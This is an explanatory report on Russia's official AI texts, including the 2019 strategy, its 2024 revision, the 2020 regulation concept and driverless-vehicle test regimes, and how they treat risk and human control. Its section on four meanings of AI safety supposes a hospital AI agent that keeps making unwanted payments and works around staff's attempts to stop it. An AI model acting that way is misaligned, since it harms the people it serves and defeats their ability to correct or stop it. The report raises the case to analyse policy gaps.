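# Russia's AI strategy, its 2024 revision and its AI ethics code: what they say about risk and human control

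## Who writes Russia's AI documents and what force they have

Russia sets out its policy on artificial intelligence in a few official texts. President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy by decree in October 2019 and amended it the same way in February 2024. Between the two decrees, the government adopted a plan for regulating AI and robotics, and a group of companies and institutions signed a voluntary ethics code. A federal law on large AI models came in July 2026.

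These texts differ considerably in how binding they are, but the same few officials and one state-controlled bank were involved in writing most of them. Russian uses a single word for both "safety" and "security", which makes it harder to tell how the texts treat risk.

### What each kind of text can compel

Under the Russian constitution, a presidential decree is binding throughout the country unless it contradicts the constitution or a federal law. Putin approved the AI strategy through Decree 490, but the decree's obligations fall on ministers, not developers, so it has less force over private companies than its legal status suggests. Putin ordered the government to write a federal project on AI by mid-December 2019, report to him every year on progress, and set aside money in each federal budget from 2020 to 2030. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*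 (2019), a translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, contains the full text in English.

The strategy attached to the decree reaches somewhat further. It is based partly on a 2014 federal law on strategic planning, and paragraph 3 makes it the basis for federal and regional programmes and for the plans of state corporations and of companies in which the state holds shares. The nuclear corporation Rosatom, for example, has to write plans that fit it. The strategy also lists principles that must be observed "during the implementation of this Strategy", so a private firm that takes no part in the implementation is not bound by them. The text does not provide for fines or inspectors.

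If the targets are missed, the remedy is political, since the government reports to the president, who can change the strategy. Paragraph 59 provides for an amendment every three years, but the first one took more than four. Putin announced it in November 2023, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He adopted it as Decree 124 on 15 February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The Russian state news agency TASS counted around 40 pages of changes to a strategy that originally ran to about 20.

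Putin also issues binding orders in a less formal way, through the instruction (*poruchenie*), which assigns a task to a named official, region or company. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence* judged that a series of these instructions would in effect be the core of the 2019 strategy, because they made Gazprom Neft, Sberbank, Rosatom, Russian Railways and other large corporations responsible for carrying it out. KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* describes a later set, in which Putin told the government and the heads of regions to draw up a national plan for introducing generative AI. How fast a region adopts AI is to count most in its yearly digital rating, and governors probably pay more attention to that than to any principle in the strategy.

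A government "concept" ranks lower. In Russian administrative usage, the word means a statement of intended policy, roughly a plan for laws not yet written. The government approved its concept for AI and robotics on 19 August 2020 by order 2129-r. The "r" stands for *rasporyazhenie*, the form the Russian government uses for acts that lay down no general legal rules. The order, Правительство Российской Федерации's *Об утверждении Концепции развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2020), is addressed to the federal executive bodies and the space corporation Roscosmos. ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020) quotes Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin describing the concept as a set of principles for improving regulations and removing barriers. A ministry drafting a bill should follow the concept,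 but it imposes no obligations that a company could breach.

A federal law can impose duties on anyone, and it outranks decrees and government orders. Both houses of parliament pass it and the president signs it, as happened with the July 2026 law on large foundation models (general-purpose AI models that others build on). The upper house approved that law on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), and it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the government may now decide in which cases, such as government information systems, users may run only models from two new legal categories, "sovereign" and "national". A supplier whose model is in neither category can lose those customers. No strategy or concept has that effect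 by itself, though much of the law's effect depends on what the government decides.

The ethics code has no legal force. It binds only those who choose to sign it, and a commission oversees it. Paragraph 49 of the strategy had called for ethical rules on how people and AI interact, and the first signatories adopted the code in Moscow in October 2021. The AI Alliance, an association of large companies, runs it.

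### The authors, and why a bank is among them

The Presidential Administration, which calls itself the Presidential Executive Office in English, is the president's staff and prepares his decrees. Putin had the Administration draft the 2024 revision together with the government and the AI Alliance.

Responsibility for AI within the government has been divided among several bodies. CSET's *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a ministry notice, lists the Ministry of Economic Development as the main AI policymaking body. *National Strategy for AI Development*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, instead lists the Ministry of Digital Development, alongside the government as a whole. The strategy left coordination to a government commission on digital development. In June 2025 the government decided to create an AI Development Centre under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko.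 According to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025), its main tasks are to identify successful AI projects and replicate them elsewhere, advise on methods, and coordinate the work of the state, business and the regions.

Putin then moved coordination closer to himself by creating a presidential commission on AI by decree on 26 February 2026. The commission must align federal bodies, the central bank and the regions, and work out measures for Russia's "technological leadership", from foundation models to chips and the electricity to run them. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* does not list safety among the commission's tasks.

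The commission's membership is a fair guide to who has influence. Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of the president's staff, chaired its second meeting on 15 July 2026. The Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) lists among those present the ministers of finance, industry and digital development, the chief executive of the online marketplace Wildberries, an adviser to the head of the technology company Yandex, and German Gref, who runs Sberbank. Grigorenko has since left the government, and on 26 November Putin made Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko co-chair in his place, as Балакирев reported in *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо Григоренко* (2026).

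Gref heads Sber, Russia's largest bank, which was called Sberbank until 2020 and often still is. The state owns just over half of it.

Sber's role in AI policy comes partly from its ownership. As a company with state participation, it has to build the national strategy into its plans, and the president can give it tasks much as he would a ministry. Business Recorder's *Putin orders Russian govt and top bank to develop AI cooperation* reports that Putin instructed the government and Sber to develop cooperation with China in AI research, and describes the bank as leading Russia's AI efforts. Paragraph 55 of the strategy relies on money from state-linked companies and private investors as well as the budget. Sber has cash, customer data and programmers, and it builds GigaChat, one of the main Russian language models. Its head, Gref, was economy minister from 2000 to 2007, and the notice that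 CSET translated lists him as co-chair of an official subcommittee on AI with the current economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov.

Putin gives his main yearly speech on AI at AI Journey, a conference that the bank Sber organises. At the November 2026 conference, he proposed an updated national strategy running to 2036 and an accompanying national action plan, as Балакирев reported in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (2026).

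The AI Alliance represents Sber and the other large companies collectively. Paragraph 54 of the 2019 strategy had called for such a body, an association of organisations that develop and introduce AI. Paragraphs 56 and 59 require the government to involve the association when it draws up the action plan and when it prepares amendments to the strategy.

Something similar is now happening with rules for AI agents, meaning systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by signing contracts or making payments. In Коммерсантъ's *Путин* (2026), a news item in the business daily Kommersant, Putin leaves it to digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI Alliance to agree on such rules and propose them to the government. Sber is both a bank and a member of the Alliance, so it can take part in at least two ways. A decent argument for this arrangement is that the people who build and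 run agents know best where they fail, but a firm that sells agents also gains from a short list of forbidden actions. We can't tell from seats and assignments who wrote which clause, but they make it unsurprising that the documents so often read like plans for an industry.

### Four things that "AI safety" can mean

If a regional hospital in Russia let an AI agent order drugs and pay suppliers, things could go wrong in four ways. The agent could order the wrong dose and make a patient ill, which is harm to an individual. An intruder could get in through the agent and copy the patient records, which is a failure of information security. If the model behind the agent belonged to a foreign company and that company cut Russia off, every hospital that relied on it would stop at once, and officials would treat this as a matter of state security. Finally, the agent could go on making payments that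 nobody wanted and work around the staff's attempts to stop it. Researchers call this loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct it or switch it off.

All of these can be called AI safety problems, but they need different remedies. Careful testing helps the patient, and access controls protect the records. A domestic model removes the foreign supplier's hold over the hospital, but it doesn't prevent the runaway payments, because a model built in Moscow can escape its operators' control as easily as one built in California. So a document can show great concern for one kind of safety and offer nothing on another.

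The Russian texts contain plenty on the first three. Paragraph 19 of the 2019 strategy rules out using AI to deliberately harm people and organisations. Paragraph 34 addresses information security through common standards for secure and fault-tolerant software, and paragraph 40 does so through the protection of personal data. Paragraph 23 includes national security among the strategy's goals.

Putin expressed the state-security sense most vividly at the November 2026 conference, where he warned that Russia must not end up in a position where someone abroad presses a button and everything stops working, or where someone covertly uses a program for their own ends. Коммерсантъ's *Путин* (2026), another Kommersant item from that day, reports that he linked this fear to the foreign firms that "simply left" and put Russian enterprises in difficulty. He extended it to ideas, saying that a model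 trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people.

Loss of control is much harder to find. The closest recent official statement is Putin's call, in the same speech, to limit the powers of AI agents and specify which actions they may not carry out without a human. Such limits would help against a runaway agent, but his concern was mostly commercial. He spoke of contracts and payments and proposed liability insurance for developers and services in case the AI makes mistakes. Insurance would address costly errors but not an agent that resists correction.

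Russian makes this sorting harder because *bezopasnost*, literally the absence of danger, means both "safety" and "security", and a translator has to pick one each time. In the Russian text, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (Президент Российской Федерации, 2019), *bezopasnost* is the heading of the principle in paragraph 19 about not harming people, which also covers preventing and minimising the risk of negative consequences from AI. CSET translates the heading as "security". In a Russian presidential document, that word will probably make English readers think of hackers and spies, although the definition is closer to what they would call "safety". CSET does use "safety" for the same word in paragraph 21, where it concerns employees in dangerous jobs.

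The translators' choice between "safety" and "security" suits each clause, so counting how often "safety" occurs in an English version is useless as a measure of how much weight a document gives it. Readers have to judge the meaning from context, which is sometimes unclear. At the November conference Putin also wanted Russia itself to control the *bezopasnost*, quality and behaviour of its foundation models. Beside "behaviour", the word looks like safety. *Путин* (2026), from the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы, summarises the speech, and the sentence just before this one warns that nobody must ever be able to use AI against Russia, which makes "security" seem at least as good a translation.

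### Timeline, 2019 to November 2026

| Date | Document | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2019 | National strategy for AI to 2030 (Decree 490) | Strategy approved by presidential decree |
| 19 August 2020 | Concept for regulating AI and robotics to 2024 (order 2129-r) | Government concept |
| October 2021 | AI Ethics Code | Voluntary code |
| 15 February 2024 | Revision of the national strategy (Decree 124) | Presidential decree |
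| June 2025 | Decision to create the AI Development Centre | Government decision |
| 26 February 2026 | Decree creating the presidential commission on AI | Presidential decree |
| 26 July 2026 | Law on large foundation models (date of publication) | Federal law |
| 26 November 2026 | Proposals for a strategy to 2036 and for limits on AI agents | Presidential speech, with no legal force of its own |

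## The 2019 national strategy

The strategy Putin approved in October 2019 is mostly a plan for building an industry. Its 59 numbered paragraphs deal with research, software, data, hardware, staff and regulation, and risk comes up only in scattered clauses. Sberbank coordinated the drafting, with the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group and the oil company Gazprom Neft, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020). The drafters wrote most fully about the danger that Russia would fall behind.

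### Purpose and definition of AI

Paragraph 23 sets three goals: a better life for the population, national security and public order, and lasting competitiveness for the Russian economy, with leading positions in AI worldwide. CSET translates part of the second goal as "rule of law", but the Russian word, *pravoporyadok*, is closer to "law and order".

According to paragraphs 16 to 18 of the strategy, a few dominant firms are raising barriers against newcomers to the world market, and Russia needs the strategy to join the leading countries and so remain technologically independent. The strategy also warns that if Russia develops too little competitive AI, its science will slow down and its economy will lag. The Ministry of Economic Development was blunter in its December 2019 notice, which CSET translated. It warned that if the state neglects AI, competing countries will divide the world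 market among themselves.

Forecasts of that market's size differed widely. The strategy forecasts growth from $21.5 billion in 2018 to almost $140 billion by 2024. TASS's *Putin approves National Strategy for AI until 2030* (2019) reported that Putin spoke of roughly $500 billion by the same year.

Paragraph 5 defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm. Its results on specific tasks must also be at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The set includes infrastructure, software and the processes for handling data. A program that learns but performs worse than a person therefore falls outside the definition, even if its mistakes cause serious harm.

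The definition does not distinguish between a system that gives advice and one that acts on its own, though the difference matters a great deal for human control. It treats a program that drafts a payment order the same as one that sends it. Paragraph 5 does list robotics and the control of unmanned vehicles separately, as "related areas". Eurasia Daily Monitor pointed out that Russia had already tested both in Syria.

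### The seven principles

Paragraph 19 lists seven principles for developing and using AI. They are noun phrases, such as "support for competition", that do not name who must comply, so readers must infer this from the content.

The principle on human rights and liberties places duties mainly on the state. It covers the rights guaranteed by Russian and international law but names only the right to work, adding that people must have the chance to learn the skills they need in a digital economy. The drafters were probably thinking of people who lose their jobs to machines. The strategy deals with privacy later, in its paragraphs on data, which also call for medical records and surveillance video to be put on public platforms for developers to use.

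In CSET's translation, the security principle prohibits using AI "for the purpose of intentionally inflicting harm on individuals and legal entities". It also calls for "the prevention and minimization of the risks of negative consequences" from the use of AI.

The first half concerns people who intend harm, such as a fraudster who clones a voice or a company that uses AI to sabotage a competitor. Most of this was presumably illegal already. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, since armies build them to do harm on purpose. The strategy does not mention military uses. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia opposed a ban on such weapons at the United Nations and argued for a "due level of human control", with each state free to choose the form that control takes.

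The second half covers unintended harm, which developers, operators and regulators would have to prevent. "Negative consequences" is broad enough to include a wrong drug dose, a biased hiring program or mass unemployment. Read literally, it even includes loss of control, because an agent that keeps making payments against its owner's will is a negative consequence of using AI.

But the phrase is too broad to give an engineer much to act on. It doesn't distinguish a faulty invoice from a national disaster. It doesn't require anyone to test a system before release, report accidents or keep a way to switch the system off. It also covers only the *use* of AI, so it would not clearly apply if a model did damage during training. Paragraph 25 partly closes this gap by calling for an "integrated security system" from creation to use, but it doesn't describe that system.

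The transparency principle requires developers and sellers to make it possible to explain how an AI system works and reaches its results, and to give users equal access to information about the algorithms in a product. The first requirement is demanding, since paragraph 8 describes neural networks as extremely difficult to interpret. The strategy presents that difficulty mainly as an obstacle to adoption, because people don't trust results they don't understand.

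Paragraph 8 also contains the strategy's only reference to people overruling AI, which is easy to miss in English. In CSET's translation, the user may reject a neural network's results, while the Russian text says that a human may cancel them (*otmeneny chelovekom*). The strategy presents this as a consequence of neural networks being hard to interpret, perhaps even as a drawback, and does not require anyone to preserve the ability.

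In the 2019 strategy, technological sovereignty means a "necessary level" of self-sufficiency in AI, including through the predominant use of domestic technology. This falls mostly on buyers, especially ministries and state companies. The strategy doesn't define the necessary level. It also calls for Russian specialists to contribute to international open-source projects, so sovereignty in 2019 still allowed considerable exchange with foreigners.

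The principle of "innovation cycle integrity" requires research institutes and industry to work closely together. The sixth principle, called "reasonable thrift" in the translation and "cost-effectiveness" in a commentary on the strategy by CSET (2019), requires ministries to give priority to carrying out and adapting existing policy measures. A proposal for a new AI safety regulator would have had to overcome that preference.

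The last principle, support for competition, prohibits actions that restrict competition between Russian AI organisations. It binds the state and large companies but does not protect foreign firms. Sberbank's position made the principle awkward from the start. The bank ran the drafting of the national AI roadmap, and Defense One's *Russia's AI Quest is State-Driven* (2019) reports that critics objected to the government's heavy involvement in that process and wanted a larger role for private companies.

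### Strong AI as a research goal

The Russian documents use "strong AI" for what English speakers usually call artificial general intelligence. Paragraph 9 describes it as AI that can solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person can. Everything developers had built with machine learning by then counts as "weak" AI, which can solve only highly specialised problems.

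The same paragraph contains the strategy's one warning about strong AI. It says that creating strong AI may bring positive changes in key areas of life, but may also lead to negative consequences "caused by the social and technological changes" that accompany the development of AI. The Russian text also attributes the negative consequences to these changes. This description fits job losses well, but it fits poorly with a strong AI acting against its makers' intentions, because that harm would come from the system itself. Only the word "technological" leaves some room for that case.

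The other passages on strong AI treat it as something to build. Paragraph 5 lists it among the purposes of "prospective" AI methods. Paragraph 30 makes creating it an aim of basic research, with priorities that include autonomous self-learning, algorithms that adapt to new tasks, and systems that break difficult tasks into parts by themselves. These abilities would make AI more useful but harder to supervise. Paragraph 31 calls for continuous state support so that Russia leads in such methods. None of these paragraphs makes that support conditional on research into keeping strong AI under control.

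Paragraph 57 comes nearest to such research. It calls for studies that forecast AI's development and the social and ethical effects of its use, and requires managers to take the results into account. The government followed this up to some extent in the federal project that funded much of the strategy. The project's passport, a planning document from August 2020, provides for at least six research centres a year, in fields including strong AI, trusted system software and the ethics of AI. The centres had to produce papers, software frameworks and lecture courses, employ postgraduates and find industrial partners. The passport sets them no safety target.

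The 2019 strategy does not warn that a loss of control over AI could threaten humanity. *Искусственный интеллект в России* (Gokhberg, Turovets, Vishnevskiy and colleagues, 2025), a later monitoring report from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, mentions that leading experts have called for a pause in training powerful neural networks because of this danger.

### Decisions that AI systems may take

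Paragraph 49 calls for legal conditions under which AI systems may make some decisions themselves, including when state bodies carry out their functions. CSET's translation says "individual decision-making", which could suggest a general power to decide, but the Russian phrase, *otdelnye resheniya*, means particular decisions.

The first of two exceptions covers decisions that might infringe people's rights and legitimate interests. If a city let software handle parking permits, the software could grant a permit, since the applicant loses nothing, but a refusal might well infringe the applicant's interests. A city that followed the paragraph strictly would therefore let the software approve the easy cases and pass the rest to an official. Approvals can also hurt people. Neighbours might object to a permit for a bar, for example, and the paragraph doesn't set out how to identify such cases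 in advance.

The second exception is for state functions that ensure the safety of the population and the state. Police work, border control and emergency response would presumably qualify. This is the strategy's firmest limit on machine authority, but the strategy gives no reason for it. The aim may have been to prevent dangerous mistakes, or simply to keep the state's coercive powers with officials.

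Both exceptions restrict only the formal authority to decide, so they don't affect a system that advises a police officer, even if the officer always follows the advice. They also appear in a list of directions for future lawmaking and don't prohibit anything by themselves. Elsewhere the strategy shows little caution about sensitive uses. Paragraph 22 lists choosing drug doses and automating surgery among the ways AI can improve health care, without requiring a doctor to supervise.

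### How much of the text concerns risk

The number of paragraphs under each heading is one indication of the strategy's priorities. Paragraph 24 sets six tasks, each covered later under its own heading. The table assigns every numbered paragraph to the subject of its heading and counts each lettered item in the main list under that heading as one measure.

| Subject of the heading | Paragraphs | Number of paragraphs | Measures |
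|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 29–33 | 5 | 7 |
| Software | 34–36 | 3 | 4 |
| Data | 37–41 | 5 | 2 |
| Hardware | 42–44 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff and public awareness | 45–47 | 3 | 7 |
| Regulation | 48–51 | 4 | 7 |
| Risk or safety | none | 0 | 0 |

This rule can undercount risk, which could appear under any of the headings. A broader rule counts each of the 59 paragraphs with at least one clause that names a harm from AI or its data, or calls for a safeguard against one. Ten paragraphs qualify: 9, 19, 25, 34, 39, 40, 48, 49, 51 and 57. Two more are arguable. Paragraph 8 describes the opacity of neural networks, but as a problem of trust. Paragraph 56 requires the government to describe the risks of implementing the strategy, which sounds more like delays and overspending than harm from AI.

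Ten of the paragraphs, between a sixth and a fifth, touch on risk, but none deals only with risk. Paragraph 34, for instance, lists standards for security and fault tolerance last, after help for young specialists and incentives for open-source work.

The paragraphs on regulation also favor promoting AI. Paragraph 48 justifies new rules and ethical standards as a way to stimulate AI, and it warns that excessive regulation might significantly slow development. Paragraph 45 includes informing the public about "the benefits and the safety" of AI products, which assumes they are safe.

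### Targets for 2024 and 2030

| Area | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Significant growth in papers and citations, registered intellectual property, and applied solutions in use | No separate target |
| Software | Open-source libraries by Russian specialists in wide use worldwide | Russian developers among the leaders of the world market |
| Data | Datasets available to Russian organisations on public platforms, with personal data reliably protected | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks |
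| Hardware | High-performance data centres; Russian microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones | Microprocessors widely available at home and abroad; data centres based on Russian ones |
| Staff | Significantly more people with AI skills; attractive pay and conditions | World-class courses; no shortage of specialists |
| Regulation | The legal conditions that the strategy needs | A flexible system that guarantees public safety and stimulates AI |

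Only two of these targets include a safeguard: the protection of personal data by 2024 and public safety by 2030. Hardly any can be checked as written, because "significant" growth is too vague to measure. CSET (2022) describes the goals as "qualitative" in a guide to its translations. The drafters left the numbers to a later action plan, which the economy ministry expected to write in 2020.

The federal project's passport set a target of raising the number of Russian papers at top AI conferences from 33 in 2019 to 90 in 2024, and the number of AI specialists trained each year from 650 to 4,241. The project was also to support 1,199 companies by the end of 2024. Its other three indicators were the share of federal ministries introducing AI, the size of the AI community, and how satisfied people interested in AI were with working conditions in Russia. The last had no starting value or target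 because officials had not yet worked out how to measure it. No indicator tracked accidents or harm. The nearest thing to safety work was a series of studies on information security, which the passport assigned to the Academy of Cryptography.

### Contemporary assessments

Foreign analysts in 2019 and 2020 mostly judged the strategy by its own standard, whether Russia could catch up. CSET complained that the metrics were vague and that the text didn't identify the coordinating commission's leaders or members. It expected delays without accountability and enforcement, and was unsure whether the money had been secured. The commentary also contrasted Russia's approach to data with that of the United States, where a 2019 executive order opened government data to private developers. The Russian drafters wanted priority access to public platforms for Russian state bodies as well as Russian organisations.

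Funding was on its way, but sources gave different amounts. Defense One reported that the government had raised its six-year AI budget from $1.3 billion to about $6.1 billion during 2019, and raised concerns that officials would misappropriate some of it. The Carnegie Endowment cited a proposed roadmap worth 244 billion roubles up to 2024, including 112 billion from Sberbank and 91 billion from the federal budget. It also noted a separate proposal for a 120-billion-rouble federal project and "some confusion" over which instrument was which.

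Few observers expected Russia to become a world leader in AI. The Carnegie Endowment gave it no chance of catching up with the United States and China, but thought it might lead in certain areas. Russia had three of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers at the time, against 228 in China and 117 in the United States. Konaev and Dunham (2020), in *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, also placed Russia behind both countries in hardware, data, talent and investment. Eurasia Daily Monitor was more hopeful and suggested that strong government control might be an advantage, at least in the short to medium term.

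### The record on the 2024 goals

Research did best. In 2024 Russian authors published 165 AI articles in journals ranked in the top quarter and 111 papers at top conferences, against a plan of 90 for each. These figures come from the science ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. The number of conference papers had more than tripled since 2019.

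The ministry also reported that Russian AI research had exceeded its target h-index of 56 and reached 78, meaning that 78 papers had at least 78 citations each. This is weaker evidence because the target was too low. The index had already reached 76 or 84 in 2023, depending on the database, according to Minobrnauki's *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения*. All these figures concern publications, but the strategy also called for more registered intellectual property and more solutions in practical use.

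According to www1.ru's *More than Half of Major Russian Companies Implemented AI in Business Processes* (2025), the consultancy Yakov and Partners found that 54% of Russia's top 300 companies used AI in at least one business function in 2024, but none had yet confirmed using it on a full scale. Gokhberg and colleagues describe demand for AI as fragmented and mostly confined to big business. They attribute this to high costs, staff shortages and poor basic digital systems in some industries, and say that restrictions on the supply of components make these problems worse.

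Russia fell far short of its microprocessor target. Baikal Electronics, one of the country's main processor designers, sold 85,000 chips between 2012 and the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Baikal has produced 85,000 of its CPUs since 2012*. Most were low-end models designed to be embedded in other devices, and the company had obtained them before 2022.

Baikal had relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which stopped shipping to it in 2022 because of sanctions over Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. TechSpot's *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate* reports that about half of the chips Baikal then produced were defective. A deputy minister announced in autumn 2024 that supplies had resumed, but the deliveries included processors that had been stuck abroad, according to TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Resumes Baikal-S Processor Production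 Despite Sanctions* (2024). This evidence is more about supply than speed, but it shows a domestic industry far from matching the world's best. The computing power available to Russian companies and state agencies is likely to keep lagging, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down*.

Sanctions and war were not in the 2019 plan, so missing the target doesn't show that it was hopeless from the start, though parity within five years was always ambitious. The war also hurt the goal of making Russia an attractive place for AI specialists to work. The economist Kiselev (2026) writes in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that a huge number of them emigrated instead. Kiselev regards GigaChat and similar Russian products as niche goods for the domestic market, especially the state sector. Gokhberg and colleagues are more positive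 and count Russia among the few countries with their own foundations in AI, including large models. These assessments can both be right, since a country can build its own models without selling many abroad.

The legal conditions due by 2024 were only partly in place. In July of that year Russia amended its law on legal test regimes, adding provisions on liability for harm caused by AI. These regimes temporarily suspend ordinary rules so that companies can try out a technology. A broader concept for regulating AI up to 2030 was still a draft in August 2025. The draft set out principles for future laws but no specific regulatory initiatives, according to PLUSworld's *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025).

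## The 2020 regulation concept and the legal test regimes

The 2019 strategy called for rules favourable to AI but left others to write them. The government planned those rules in its concept for regulating AI and robotics, approved in August 2020. The concept's main tool, the legal test regime, already had its own law, dated 31 July 2020.

### Restriction as the exception

The concept has ten principles for regulators, and the first is "stimulation as the basis of regulation". The second allows restrictive rules where AI carries an objectively high risk of harm to people, their rights, or the interests of society and the state. A few pages later, the concept sets a higher threshold, under which AI should face no regulatory limits unless it poses a high risk to life and health. This threshold leaves out rights, so a hiring program that always rejects older applicants would hardly meet it,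 though it might meet the one in the second principle. The concept does not allow AI that clearly threatens defence or state security at all.

Under the concept, officials deciding what to restrict should weigh the possible harm, adjusted for its likelihood, against the benefit of using the technology. This works reasonably well for frequent accidents, which can be counted. For a rare disaster, the result depends on a probability that nobody has measured, and the concept has no method for estimating it.

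The drafters preferred light tools such as self-regulation and ethics codes, and wanted developers to help draft the legal rules. They accepted mandatory certification only in exceptional cases, and only once the relevant standards existed. They admitted that consumers can't always understand or predict how AI products work, but advised against any additional restrictions on such products before 2024. The chapters on individual industries mostly list obstacles to remove, such as slow registration of medical AI and "excessive" certification tests for driverless cars. The drafters proposed a "local regulatory guillotine" to remove these obstacles quickly.

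### Human control and future risks

The concept also lists human control among its five ethical norms, but the norm applies only as far as possible given "the required degree of autonomy" and other circumstances. This weakens it considerably, because a developer can satisfy the norm by designing a product that needs a lot of autonomy.

Elsewhere the concept is more cautious, saying that until at least 2024 the law should let AI take only selected legally significant decisions, and only where this poses no threat to fundamental rights, defence or state security. It also calls for a way to review decisions that officials make with AI. For consumer products that could cause harm, it asks lawmakers to work out when a "red button" for stopping the system in an emergency is necessary, and when a "black box" should record what happened. This is more concrete than anything on human control in the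 2019 strategy, but it only asks lawmakers to study the question.

The 2020 concept proposed loosening human control in "smart cities", so that people would no longer have to take part in each action and would instead set goals and supervise. The proposal covers traffic management and utilities, but also video surveillance with biometric identification, where a mistake can lead the police to the wrong person.

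The concept comes closest to addressing loss of control where it calls on the state, "as a general rule", to limit the development, circulation and use of AI systems that can purposefully harm people on their own initiative. This goes further than the strategy's security principle, which covers only use. But the norm would probably not cover an agent that keeps making unwanted payments, because the agent has no purpose of harming anyone. "As a general rule" also allows exceptions, and the concept lists "special and dual-purpose" AI, which can include military systems, among the candidates for test regimes.

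The concept doesn't discuss hypothetical future risks such as strong AI or a catastrophe on the scale of humanity. On liability, it states that the actual level of the technology did not require fundamental changes in the law. That was a defensible view for a plan covering four years, although the concept does address the question of who owns works that a machine creates.

### What the government carried out

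According to *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025), the government had carried out more than half of the concept's provisions by late 2024. All three authors work for Sberbank, so the assessment comes from inside the industry.

In medicine, officials mostly adapted the permanent rules. The health ministry classified software as a medical product in July 2020, and in November the government approved rules for registering AI systems. The health regulator has at most 50 working days to complete a registration, not counting clinical tests. For AI in general, officials planned 131 technical standards for 2021 to 2024 but did not make certification mandatory.

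A July 2023 law introduced new duties for websites that use recommendation algorithms. They have to disclose that they use them and publish a description of how the algorithms work.

It's unclear how much the barriers had mattered to developers. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. Removing barriers may have caused the fall, but most developers didn't see regulation as a major obstacle even in 2021.

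### How a legal test regime works

Under the July 2020 law, No. 258-FZ, a company or a public body can propose a legal test regime by submitting a draft programme that covers the technology, the territory, the rules to suspend and the conditions that replace them. The Ministry of Economic Development coordinates the process with the ministry responsible for the industry. For delivery robots, it agreed common requirements with the transport ministry and then sent the draft to the government, Kommersant reported in July 2026.

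The government then establishes the regime by resolution, without a vote in parliament. Because a resolution can't override a federal law, parliament passed a companion law in July 2021 that allowed such exemptions from several statutes. The companion law covers driverless taxis, heavy cargo drones, telemedicine and the analysis of large health and economic datasets.

The suspended rules differ by regime. In transport, the main one is the requirement for a human driver. In data analysis, it is the requirement for consent, so a participating company may process anonymised personal data without asking the people it came from.

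While the regime runs, the companies report to the ministries that supervise it, and the government can suspend it or end it early. Recent regimes last three years. After that, the ordinary rules apply again unless the government extends the experiment or parliament makes the tested rules permanent. Russia had 16 regimes by 2025, most in transport and health.

Moscow has a separate regime under an April 2020 law that gives participating developers access to anonymised data. Products permitted for testing there become mandatory in the city if they prove beneficial.

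### Driverless vehicles, 2022 to 2026

In 2020, Russian transport law mostly prohibited or severely limited vehicles operating without a person. The government made its first exception for driverless cars on 9 March 2022, for a Yandex company. In parts of Moscow, the Sirius federal territory on the Black Sea and the technology town of Innopolis, the cars had to carry a test driver, who could sit in the front passenger seat. Cars with nobody inside could run only in Innopolis and the Skolkovo technology park near Moscow, with a remote human operator controlling their route and operation.

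A three-year regime for trucks followed on 17 October 2022. It covered the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg, the M-12 and the ring road around Moscow. Six companies took part, including the truck maker KAMAZ and the retailer Magnit. A third regime, from 29 December 2022, covered transport services in selected regions.

In 2026 the government extended the truck regime from 13 regions to 46, more than half the country's total. A transport ministry official said that over 120 highly automated vehicles were on Russian roads and that driverless trucks had covered 18 million km in three years. *Сенатор Евстифеев призвал перейти к полноценному регулированию беспилотных систем* (2026), a report in parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, gives these figures but not the number of crashes.

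Even if the trucks had killed nobody in 18 million km, a standard statistical rule of thumb would let us be 95% confident only that they kill fewer than one person per 6 million km. Human drivers kill far fewer people per km than that. The distance is enough to reveal common faults, such as trouble with snow or roadworks, but not to show that the trucks are as safe as human drivers.

The state is withdrawing drivers from trams in stages. The government added Nizhny Novgorod and Yekaterinburg to the tram regime in October 2026, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Правительство расширило эксперимент по беспилотным трамваям* (2026). In the Sverdlovsk region, whose capital is Yekaterinburg, trams with a test driver in the cab must cover at least 3,000 km in the first half of the regime's third year and 6,000 km in the second. Remotely controlled trams with an engineer in the passenger area must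 cover at least 1,000 km in the second half. Because these distances are minimums, they push operators to gain experience as well as restraining them.

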